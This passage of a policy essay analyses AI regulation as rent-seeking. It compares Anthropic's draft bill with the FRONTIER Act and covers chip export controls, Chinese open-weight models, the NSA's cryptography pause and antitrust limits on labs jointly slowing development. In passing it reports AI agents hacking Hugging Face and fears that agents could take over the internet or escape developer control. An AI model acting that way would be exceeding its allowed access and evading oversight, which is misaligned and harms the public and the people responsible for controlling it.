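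Anthropic's framework is harder on medium-sized rivals than FRONTIER is. It would have made every covered developer hire an independent evaluator to assess the risks of its models. A developer with steady revenue of $600 million a year would have had to do this, just as Anthropic would. FRONTIER would exempt that developer from its strictest duties because its revenue over three years, $1.8 billion, is too low. The developer would still need FRONTIER's annual audit if it spent enough on AI, but that audit checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework.

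FRONTIER has a few clauses that Yandle might have seen as favouring established developers. A model already on the market needs no report until its developer substantially changes it. Developers that qualify as large when the law passes get a year to publish a safety framework, while those that qualify after the first year get 90 days. These advantages are small, because a growing company can anticipate the deadline and the safety framework must cover old models too. A large developer may not operate a frontier model without registering, but registration only requires it to file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a fee, and the bill does not say that officials may refuse a registration.

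FRONTIER also lets officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. Raising them as computing gets cheaper could spare more companies from the law, which is the opposite of a barrier to entry. The ban on lowering them could leave a dangerous model outside the law if developers learn to train one with less computing power.

### Who may evaluate the models

Both bills require outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and developers may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, Stanciuc reported. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to report it.

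The main difference is that the draft contains no standards or licences for evaluators, who can certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Under FRONTIER, evaluators of the largest developers need a federal licence. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it will use and how it will keep them up to date. A licensed evaluator must assess each client at least every six months and send its report to the government and the company at the same time. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

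FRONTIER requires evaluators to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it, but does not prescribe a particular test. This is closer to a limit on sulphur emissions than to a rule requiring scrubbers, although catastrophic risk is much harder to measure than sulphur. Expert panels would advise on evaluators' licences, and the bill lets officials decide how to form the panels. If officials filled them with employees of large developers, those companies could influence which evaluators got licences.

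Bullock's objection is particularly awkward for Anthropic because the company made the same point in its June framework. There, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also recommended published standards and said that governments should explore licensing.

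### What the government must prove

The draft lets the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc, that risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft and FRONTIER use the same casualty and damage figures, so these hardly separate the two bills, although headlines concentrated on them. Cimino said Anthropic had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. SB 53 uses them to define the risks a developer must assess and plan for, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government may act. A threshold that is reasonable for paperwork may be too high for an emergency power. FRONTIER has the same weakness, although it covers more kinds of danger, including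 chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

The procedures differ much more. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must ask a federal court to stop the model, which the court could do for 45 days. According to Hashim, the department must make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court then decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

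Under FRONTIER, the suspension comes before the hearing. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model on a preliminary judgement that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days unless the Secretary issues a final one. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review the suspension only on constitutional grounds. They can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

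Cimino defended the draft's procedure by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared it with the emergency powers in workplace safety and chemicals law, but added that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer knows about the case. That example supports both Cimino's view that a court should decide and Mowshowitz's view that the decision should come before the argument.

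The draft also stops any other agency or official from suspending a model. This may not be a special favour to developers, because FRONTIER has a similar clause, which binds even the President when the reason for acting is an imminent catastrophic risk. Cimino said that Anthropic's version would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

### Which state laws would fall

Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. FRONTIER would preempt state laws on the same three subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Roll Call (2026) reported that the preemption would have lasted three years under the first draft, which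 the sponsors published in June. The July bill has no expiry date.

The FRONTIER bill requires only frontier developers to report incidents, but it stops states from making any AI developer report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with some exceptions such as laws to protect children. A smaller developer that lost control of a model might therefore not have to report it to anyone.

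Hashim says that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

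In June, Anthropic had made a rigorous federal law its condition for preemption. The draft bill did not meet that condition, because it relied on self-certified evaluators and gave no one the power to update the rules. As written, it would also have overridden the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months, which Anthropic supported.

Cimino replied that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that federal law already overrides state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law without preemption. The draft preserved whistleblower laws and state liability law, and any unclear language favoured the states. But he called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it to make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down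 a model.

That revision would address part of Bullock's objection, because a state could then supply the standards the federal bill lacks. It would not change the procedure for blocking a model, and Cimino said only that Anthropic looked forward to more discussion of that procedure. EconoTimes reported that Amodei later said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

### Burdens on rivals and relief for the sponsor

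Most of the differences between the two bills make life easier for Anthropic and its large competitors alike.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Effect of Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Covers more models |
| Evaluators | Certify themselves | Need a federal licence if they assess the largest developers | Lightens the duties of large developers |
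| Blocking a model | A court must agree first | Commerce acts first and courts review later | Makes every developer's models harder to stop |
| Updating the standards | Congress must change the law | Officials can write and update them | Fixes developers' duties at their first level |
| Suspension by states | Prohibits it on catastrophic-risk grounds | No equivalent clause | Removes another way to stop a model |
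| Security, loss of containment and automated AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions | Adds to developers' duties |

Hashim considers the last of these a meaningful improvement on FRONTIER. It is also the part of Anthropic's draft most likely to create a barrier to entry. Strict security is expensive, and a company that already has it would gain if rivals had to match it. But the revenue test protects small companies, and weak evaluation would cost medium-sized companies little.

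The draft therefore offers little support for the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to keep competitors out. It better fits the accusation that the company wants weak regulation. OpenAI and Google would have benefited from the same relief, so the draft would not have given Anthropic much of an advantage over them.

A company may also want relief because it fears the government. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz believes the government already takes models down first and argues later, without proper procedures, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5. He accepts that officials might abuse such a power but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Fear of the government is reasonable, because an official's discretion can be a barrier to entry just as a technical standard can. Under FRONTIER,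 a Secretary who favoured one developer could keep a competitor's model off the market for about 40 days with almost no interference from a court.

### Testing a clause by rewriting it

A clause that helps its sponsor may also have a sound public reason. One test is whether different wording would protect the public equally well without helping the sponsor. If nobody can find such wording, the benefit to the sponsor is probably a side effect. If it is easy to find, and especially if the sponsor has already published it, the sponsor should explain why the bill doesn't use it.

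The instruction to consider the harm of blocking a model fails this test. It has a good purpose, because many people may depend on the model and a court should know that before switching it off. But the drafters could also have told the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That would protect users just as well, and the developer would lose only an advantage in court. The omission may have been an oversight in a hurried draft, but it still favours developers.

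The rule that a court must agree first is easier to defend, since it protects companies from political retaliation. Anthropic's framework had already described a faster way to provide that protection, in which the government could impose a temporary remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework also suggested a rule that no developer should be treated differently for reasons unrelated to its models' risks and test results. Congress could add that rule to FRONTIER and let courts review an emergency order within days.

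Self-certification is a harder case. Anthropic's framework says that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and it calls for evaluations to begin within six months of the law's passage. Under FRONTIER, they would not begin until a year after the government has licensed an evaluator able to take a client, so a slow agency could delay the first assessment for a long time. Letting evaluators certify themselves would bring some outside scrutiny sooner. The shortage of evaluators justifies a temporary exemption from licensing, but the draft made the exemption permanent. Congress could instead allow self-certification for two years and require a licence afterwards.

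The framework's alternative test of $1 billion in annual research spending is easier to justify, because a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. The test would burden a well-funded newcomer with few customers, which is the sort of rival an established company might want to slow down. But removing it would leave that newcomer's model outside the law's coverage, and raising the threshold would still exempt companies that spend less than the new amount.

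FRONTIER, the bill that advocates prefer, also has a problem under this test. It protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so an evaluator that was merely careless would be protected. Some protection makes sense, because few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would limit that risk and still give evaluators a financial reason to be careful.

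## When national-security agencies join the coalition

Outsiders can check much of what companies ask for and what legislators write, because they can read bills and many lobbying letters. But national-security officials often keep their evidence secret, and sometimes their decisions too. When these officials support a restriction on AI, accusations of regulatory capture become harder to prove or rebut.

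### What a security agency adds

A security agency gives a rule a second public justification, national security. A senator who dislikes safety regulation may still vote to stop China from buying AI chips. Protecting the country is a public-spirited reason, so an official who gives it is a Baptist in Yandle's sense, even if it doesn't justify that particular rule.

The agency can also cite evidence that the public can't examine, such as a classified briefing, whereas anyone could judge the churches' arguments about the Sabbath. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, since publishing a way to break a code would help the people who want to break it. But it also means that outsiders can't tell strong evidence from weak. Secrecy weakens enforcement by Baptists too, because a safety group cannot monitor compliance with an order it has never seen.

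Agencies have interests of their own. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of government bureaus try to enlarge their budgets. An intelligence agency may also want access to companies' research and control over who else sees it. These benefits are not profits, so "bootlegger" fits an agency only loosely, but an agency, like a company, may gain from a rule that does not make the public safer.

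An agency can also act as a broker and negotiate terms with several companies, as in the government-led coalitions that Smith and Yandle describe. Or it may not need a coalition, because it already has the legal power to issue an order.

### Chip export controls

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The official reason for these export controls is that the chips could help China build weapons and surveillance systems.

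Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, loses sales under the controls and has lobbied against them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. "China hawks", who want a harder line towards Beijing, think the sales strengthen an adversary. Many safety advocates also oppose the sales, partly because American developers can take more time over safety if their Chinese rivals are further behind. Anthropic has publicly supported strict controls since early 2025. It gives security reasons, but the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

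The large cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips and rent out computing power, so whether they support a rule depends on its details. In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Trump administration to loosen a rule that limited how many chips the company could install in countries such as India and Switzerland. By November Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have restricted Nvidia's sales to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it also supported the bill.

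The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to certify, before exporting an advanced chip to China or another "country of concern", that American customers had had the first chance to buy it and that no American orders were waiting. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the bill. So did Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that considered SB 53 too weak. Nvidia replied that it did not deprive American customers in order to serve others, so the bill addressed a problem that did not exist.

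This coalition closely resembles Yandle's original. Hawks and safety advocates supplied the public argument, and companies that needed chips would have gotten priority in buying them. The priority clause is also hard to justify on security grounds alone. If Nvidia can make 100 chips and Americans want 110, China gets none. If Americans want only 70, the clause leaves 30 available for China, although the chips are just as dangerous. A direct ban would deny China the chips in both cases without giving American buyers priority.

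The clause's defenders could answer that selling a chip at home both helps the United States and keeps that chip from China, and that a partial restriction was easier to pass than a ban. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025.

The rules already in force have changed repeatedly. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then reversed course three months later for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet American limits. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

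Those payments weaken the security argument. If a chip is too dangerous for China to have, a payment to the US government doesn't make it safer. The payments also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials might want to stop.

Enforcement has tightened since then. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have spent 18 months buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, without licences through foreign subsidiaries. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

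Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explained. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

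Congress is considering a stricter law, the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks also champions. It would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften such provisions in the defence bill for 2027. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Overwatch Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. The government was still allowing H200 sales case by case.

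The bills' chances improved in early November, after news organisations reported that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang, who resigned and then returned as chief executive within two weeks, disputes that the person was a Chinese asset. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said the news made tighter chip laws more likely. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomed the new curbs on remote access as overdue. But the allegations concerned one executive's conduct, not how much Chinese developers gain from American chips, so the case for the controls was about as strong as it had been in October.

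Chip controls hurt Nvidia and Chinese AI developers most. American AI developers gain if their Chinese rivals fall behind, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain because they face less competition at home. BIS mostly enforces a policy that others dispute, so it is neither the main Baptist nor the main beneficiary.

The public has better evidence about chips than about most security claims, because anyone can look up a chip's performance or test a Chinese model. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's account of chip smuggling as "tall tales". In December 2026, according to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. The effect of export controls is less certain. Some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones, which could mean that the controls have failed or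 that Chinese developers would be ahead without them.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Some American companies have also sought limits on Chinese models. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese-made models that threaten privacy or security. DeepSeek was giving away models that competed with the ones OpenAI sold, so a ban would have helped OpenAI's business whether or not it improved security.

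The question returned in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model was slightly weaker than the best American ones, but it was open-weight, so anyone could download it. The Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the government could sanction foreign developers for "stealing from our great companies" through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

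Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions, arguing that open-weight models increase competition, lower costs and let customers control their own data without depending on one supplier. Nvidia had a commercial reason to argue this, because everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips. It used a public-spirited argument to oppose a restriction, as a bootlegger might to support one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt, a technology policy site, that their absence quickly became the main news about it. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Both had open-weight models of their own, so signing was easier for them than it would have been for Anthropic, which had never released one. OpenAI's signature did not necessarily contradict its 2025 proposals, because a company can support open models in general and distrust Chinese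 ones. But both companies signed after several days of bad publicity, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would lobby for in private.

Anthropic still refused. It said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick thought it wanted to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic had explained some of its concerns in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It argued that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if its developer releases the weights. In June it told a Senate committee that Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, had carried out the largest distillation attack it knew of.

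The complaint about distillation is partly about safety and partly about money, because a copied model could help someone build a weapon and could also take Anthropic's customers. A rule aimed at the safety problem would cover any open-weight model with dangerous abilities, including American models and models made without distillation. Sanctions on Chinese developers for copying would protect American companies' revenue but would not affect an equally dangerous model trained without distillation. Which rule policymakers choose would be better evidence of the policy's purpose than their use of the word "security".

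The evidence of copying was hard for outsiders to check. Masnick doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, as officials suggested, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. That objection does not rule out distillation from older Claude models. Anthropic had published its estimates of the number of accounts and exchanges, but only it held the full records, and it had an interest in the result. Researchers could test Kimi K3's abilities, but not determine from those tests how Moonshot had trained it.

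A ban would have helped American companies that sell access to closed models and hurt American businesses that already used Kimi or Qwen. Masnick thought it would hurt the country too, because developers elsewhere would keep building on Chinese models. Bessent's role was close to a Baptist's. He described a commercial grievance as a national one, which helped the companies with the grievance, but there is no public evidence that they asked him to threaten sanctions.

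### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

A month before that dispute, the federal government used its export-control authority against Anthropic, and the company's product Fable 5 went offline for a time. Anthropic had spent years asking for regulation and had supported export controls on chips.

Even some of Anthropic's opponents objected. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of R Street and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. They called the government's use of export controls "arbitrary, unexplained" and said it was nothing to celebrate "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy". They expected companies to delay new models if it was unclear when or why the government might act.

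Nick Gillespie, writing in Reason that month, saw the federal controls as part of a longer history of self-serving regulation. He recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had admitted in 2018 that large companies would find new rules easier to follow than small ones would. That argument about fixed compliance costs does not fit this case well, because an official who can withdraw a model for being too capable is most likely to act against the companies with the most capable models, which tend to be large.

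The order also differs from the simple, uniform rules that Yandle expected regulators to prefer. It applied to one company, and the government gave no public explanation that critics could assess. Officials can easily issue such an order, and it is difficult for anyone to show that they have applied it inconsistently.

The shutdown hurt Anthropic and its customers. Rival developers may have gained some of those customers, but there is no evidence that any rival asked for the order. Without it, the government looks more like a regulator acting alone than a member of a coalition.

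The episode counts against the idea that Anthropic had captured the federal government. It has less bearing on Sacks's accusation, which mainly concerned state laws. A company that persuades officials a technology is dangerous may not be able to choose whose product they restrict, and a critic could say that Anthropic helped bring the order on itself by telling officials for years that advanced AI was dangerous. Consistent with this, the company warned investors that regulators had used its safety disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny.

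### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. These duties can conflict. When the agency learns of a weakness in a widely used code, it can exploit the weakness to read other countries' messages or warn everyone to fix it.

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet and reported them to the government. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google also reported fast progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken internet encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

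On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A few days later, Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Google had paused too (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of the sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

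Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering permanent restrictions. Under these, people in the AI industry might need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography research. The NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking discovery, and AI companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

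The right to a first look would let the NSA exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it, and would give the agency some control over what other researchers learned. This is the strongest reason to suspect the agency of wanting the rule for its own benefit.

The NSA's public behaviour suggests that it doesn't care only about eavesdropping. On 2 December it urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to resist quantum computers. Foreign governments could read the warning too and replace codes the NSA might have hoped to break, so an agency interested only in eavesdropping would have had good reason to keep quiet.

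Officials published little evidence for the warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other federal bodies described discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In its accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several cryptographic methods without saying that anyone had broken them. It even suggested a larger version of RSA, one of the most common methods, as a temporary measure.

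People outside the NSA confirmed part of the story. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", though he couldn't give all the details. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat. Cloudflare and the British government have different interests from the NSA's, so their agreement makes the story more credible than it would be on the NSA's word alone.

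Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, that the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They named no affected method and said they would not publish how they had found the weaknesses. They were moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That will cost them money, so it is some evidence that they believe the warning.

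All this supports the advice to change codes more than a pause in research. A pause protects the public only if foreign researchers would take much longer to find the same weaknesses without American work to steal or copy. Nobody has published evidence for that. The companies' statement did not mention a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

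Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing codes makes them stronger. She co-founded Duality Technologies, so she may have a commercial interest in the field as well as expertise. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The last comparable American attempt to control encryption, in the 1990s, failed.

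One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, which is a long time if Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to see it. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so a clearance rule would force the companies to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans.

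The large AI companies might still gain something from permanent restrictions. They already deal with the NSA and can afford the lawyers and secure offices that classified work requires. A university or start-up that relied on a commercial model might lose the ability to do such research at all. The day after the joint statement, Sam Altman said on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that such decisions were its to make.

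That possible benefit is small compared with the research time the companies have lost, and there is no sign that the companies asked for the restrictions. The NSA fits the theory's roles better. It is the Baptist because it gives a public-spirited reason, the beneficiary because it would gain access and control, and the broker because it is negotiating the terms with the companies it would restrict. Since the NSA has no partner to object, this arrangement lacks the partial protection against abuse that Yandle's original coalition had because the churches and the bootleggers distrusted each other.

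The NSA also has a good claim to be involved. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. He approves of its work on encryption but describes its wider scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and it is not entirely clear why it keeps this hidden. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing developers alike.

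### Rivalry with China as an argument against regulation

In the cases above, officials or companies used rivalry with China to justify restrictions, but others use it to argue against safety rules. In 2025, supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the AI race without the ban. At a summit in Paris that year, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

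In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute that countries are competing, but asks whether giving up safety rules would bring the security that supporters promise, and examines three assumptions behind that promise.

The argument assumes that a faster country gains a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads quickly, as software does, and cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The argument also assumes that safety rules slow developers down. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" rather than destroying the car industry. That example oversimplifies, because both companies also benefited from government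 subsidies.

The last assumption is that being ahead makes a country safer even if it has fewer safeguards. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe at every stage. In the near term, weak rules leave a country exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, AI could help more people make biological weapons. In the long term, countries might race to deploy systems that they cannot control. If each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other will, both end up in more danger, which explains his title.

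Abiri's point about short leads is his strongest, and the estimate of a 90-day gap in 2026 supports it. But a short lead could still matter if it came at a decisive moment, such as when AI began to improve itself rapidly. His point also applies to some restrictions that security officials favour. If discoveries spread within months, a pause in American cryptography research will not keep them from China for long. The objection is weaker against chip controls because a chip factory is much harder to copy than software.

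Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests, giving companies freedom from oversight and politicians a simple story. Patriotic officials are the Baptists in this coalition, and companies that want lighter rules are the beneficiaries. It differs from Yandle's coalition only in opposing regulation. The public would be harmed if an accident happened that the missing rules would have prevented. Most of the evidence for the security claim is public, since anyone can compare American and Chinese models, but those comparisons don't show how much a particular safety law would slow a developer.

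People on both sides of each dispute appeal to the same rivalry:

| Policy | China as a reason to restrict | China as a reason not to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI chips to China | The chips strengthen an adversary | Sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| Using Chinese open-weight models | Chinese developers copy American models | The rest of the world will build on Chinese models anyway |
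| AI research on cryptography | China could steal the results | China will make the discoveries itself |
| Safety rules for American developers | Unsafe models give adversaries dangerous tools | Rules let China catch up |

An appeal to China is therefore weak evidence for or against a rule. The rule's supporters need to explain how much it would change what China can do, and how soon. OpenAI's March 2025 submission shows why that matters. In it, the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", suggested bans on Chinese models and asked for relief from American state laws. OpenAI may have believed these requests would help the country, but each would also have helped OpenAI.

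## When rival companies ask permission to slow down together

Governments imposed or considered the restrictions on chips, open models and cryptography, but in 2026 the largest American AI companies also began to discuss slowing down together, which they call "pacing the frontier". A slower pace could give them time to make their models safer. But these competitors would also be agreeing to offer customers less than they otherwise would, which American antitrust law exists largely to prevent.

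### The proposal to pace the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic's own research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

In July, the month OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, senior employees of several leading developers signed a public statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Sam Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

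On 12 September, Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

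Under Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this step alone. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Within nine hours, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also endorsed a slower pace, although these companies "rarely agree on anything" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

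### What antitrust law forbids and protects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, even if it hopes others will follow. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause as a limit on output.

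Safety is not an automatic defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called that defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to make that case to Congress. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were not the companies' customers. The second reason also applies to engineering, since a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer.

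Companies are much freer to ask the government for a restriction than to agree on one among themselves. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects such requests from antitrust liability. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had paid for a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and had passed off some of it as the work of independent citizens' groups. This resembles what Smith and Yandle call the covert form, in which a bootlegger makes a Baptist's argument. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, because people may petition the government for a law even if their purpose is to damage a competitor.

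In *Pennington* (1965), a miners' union and the large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to raise minimum wages for some coal suppliers, which made it harder for small mines to compete. The Court protected that request, but held that the union could break the law by privately agreeing with the large companies to impose the same wages on smaller ones.

Setting private standards can also expose companies to antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many states adopted that code as law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying because people with a commercial interest had made the decision themselves. If AI companies wrote common safety standards together, they would resemble that association more than the railroads.

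AI companies can therefore campaign together for a law that slows all of them, even if they expect to profit from it. But they may violate antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down before Congress acts. Either the campaign or the agreement could be rent-seeking, since the doctrine only covers what is legal.

The legal risk also depends on how a pause works. Felstead assesses several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models.

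| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
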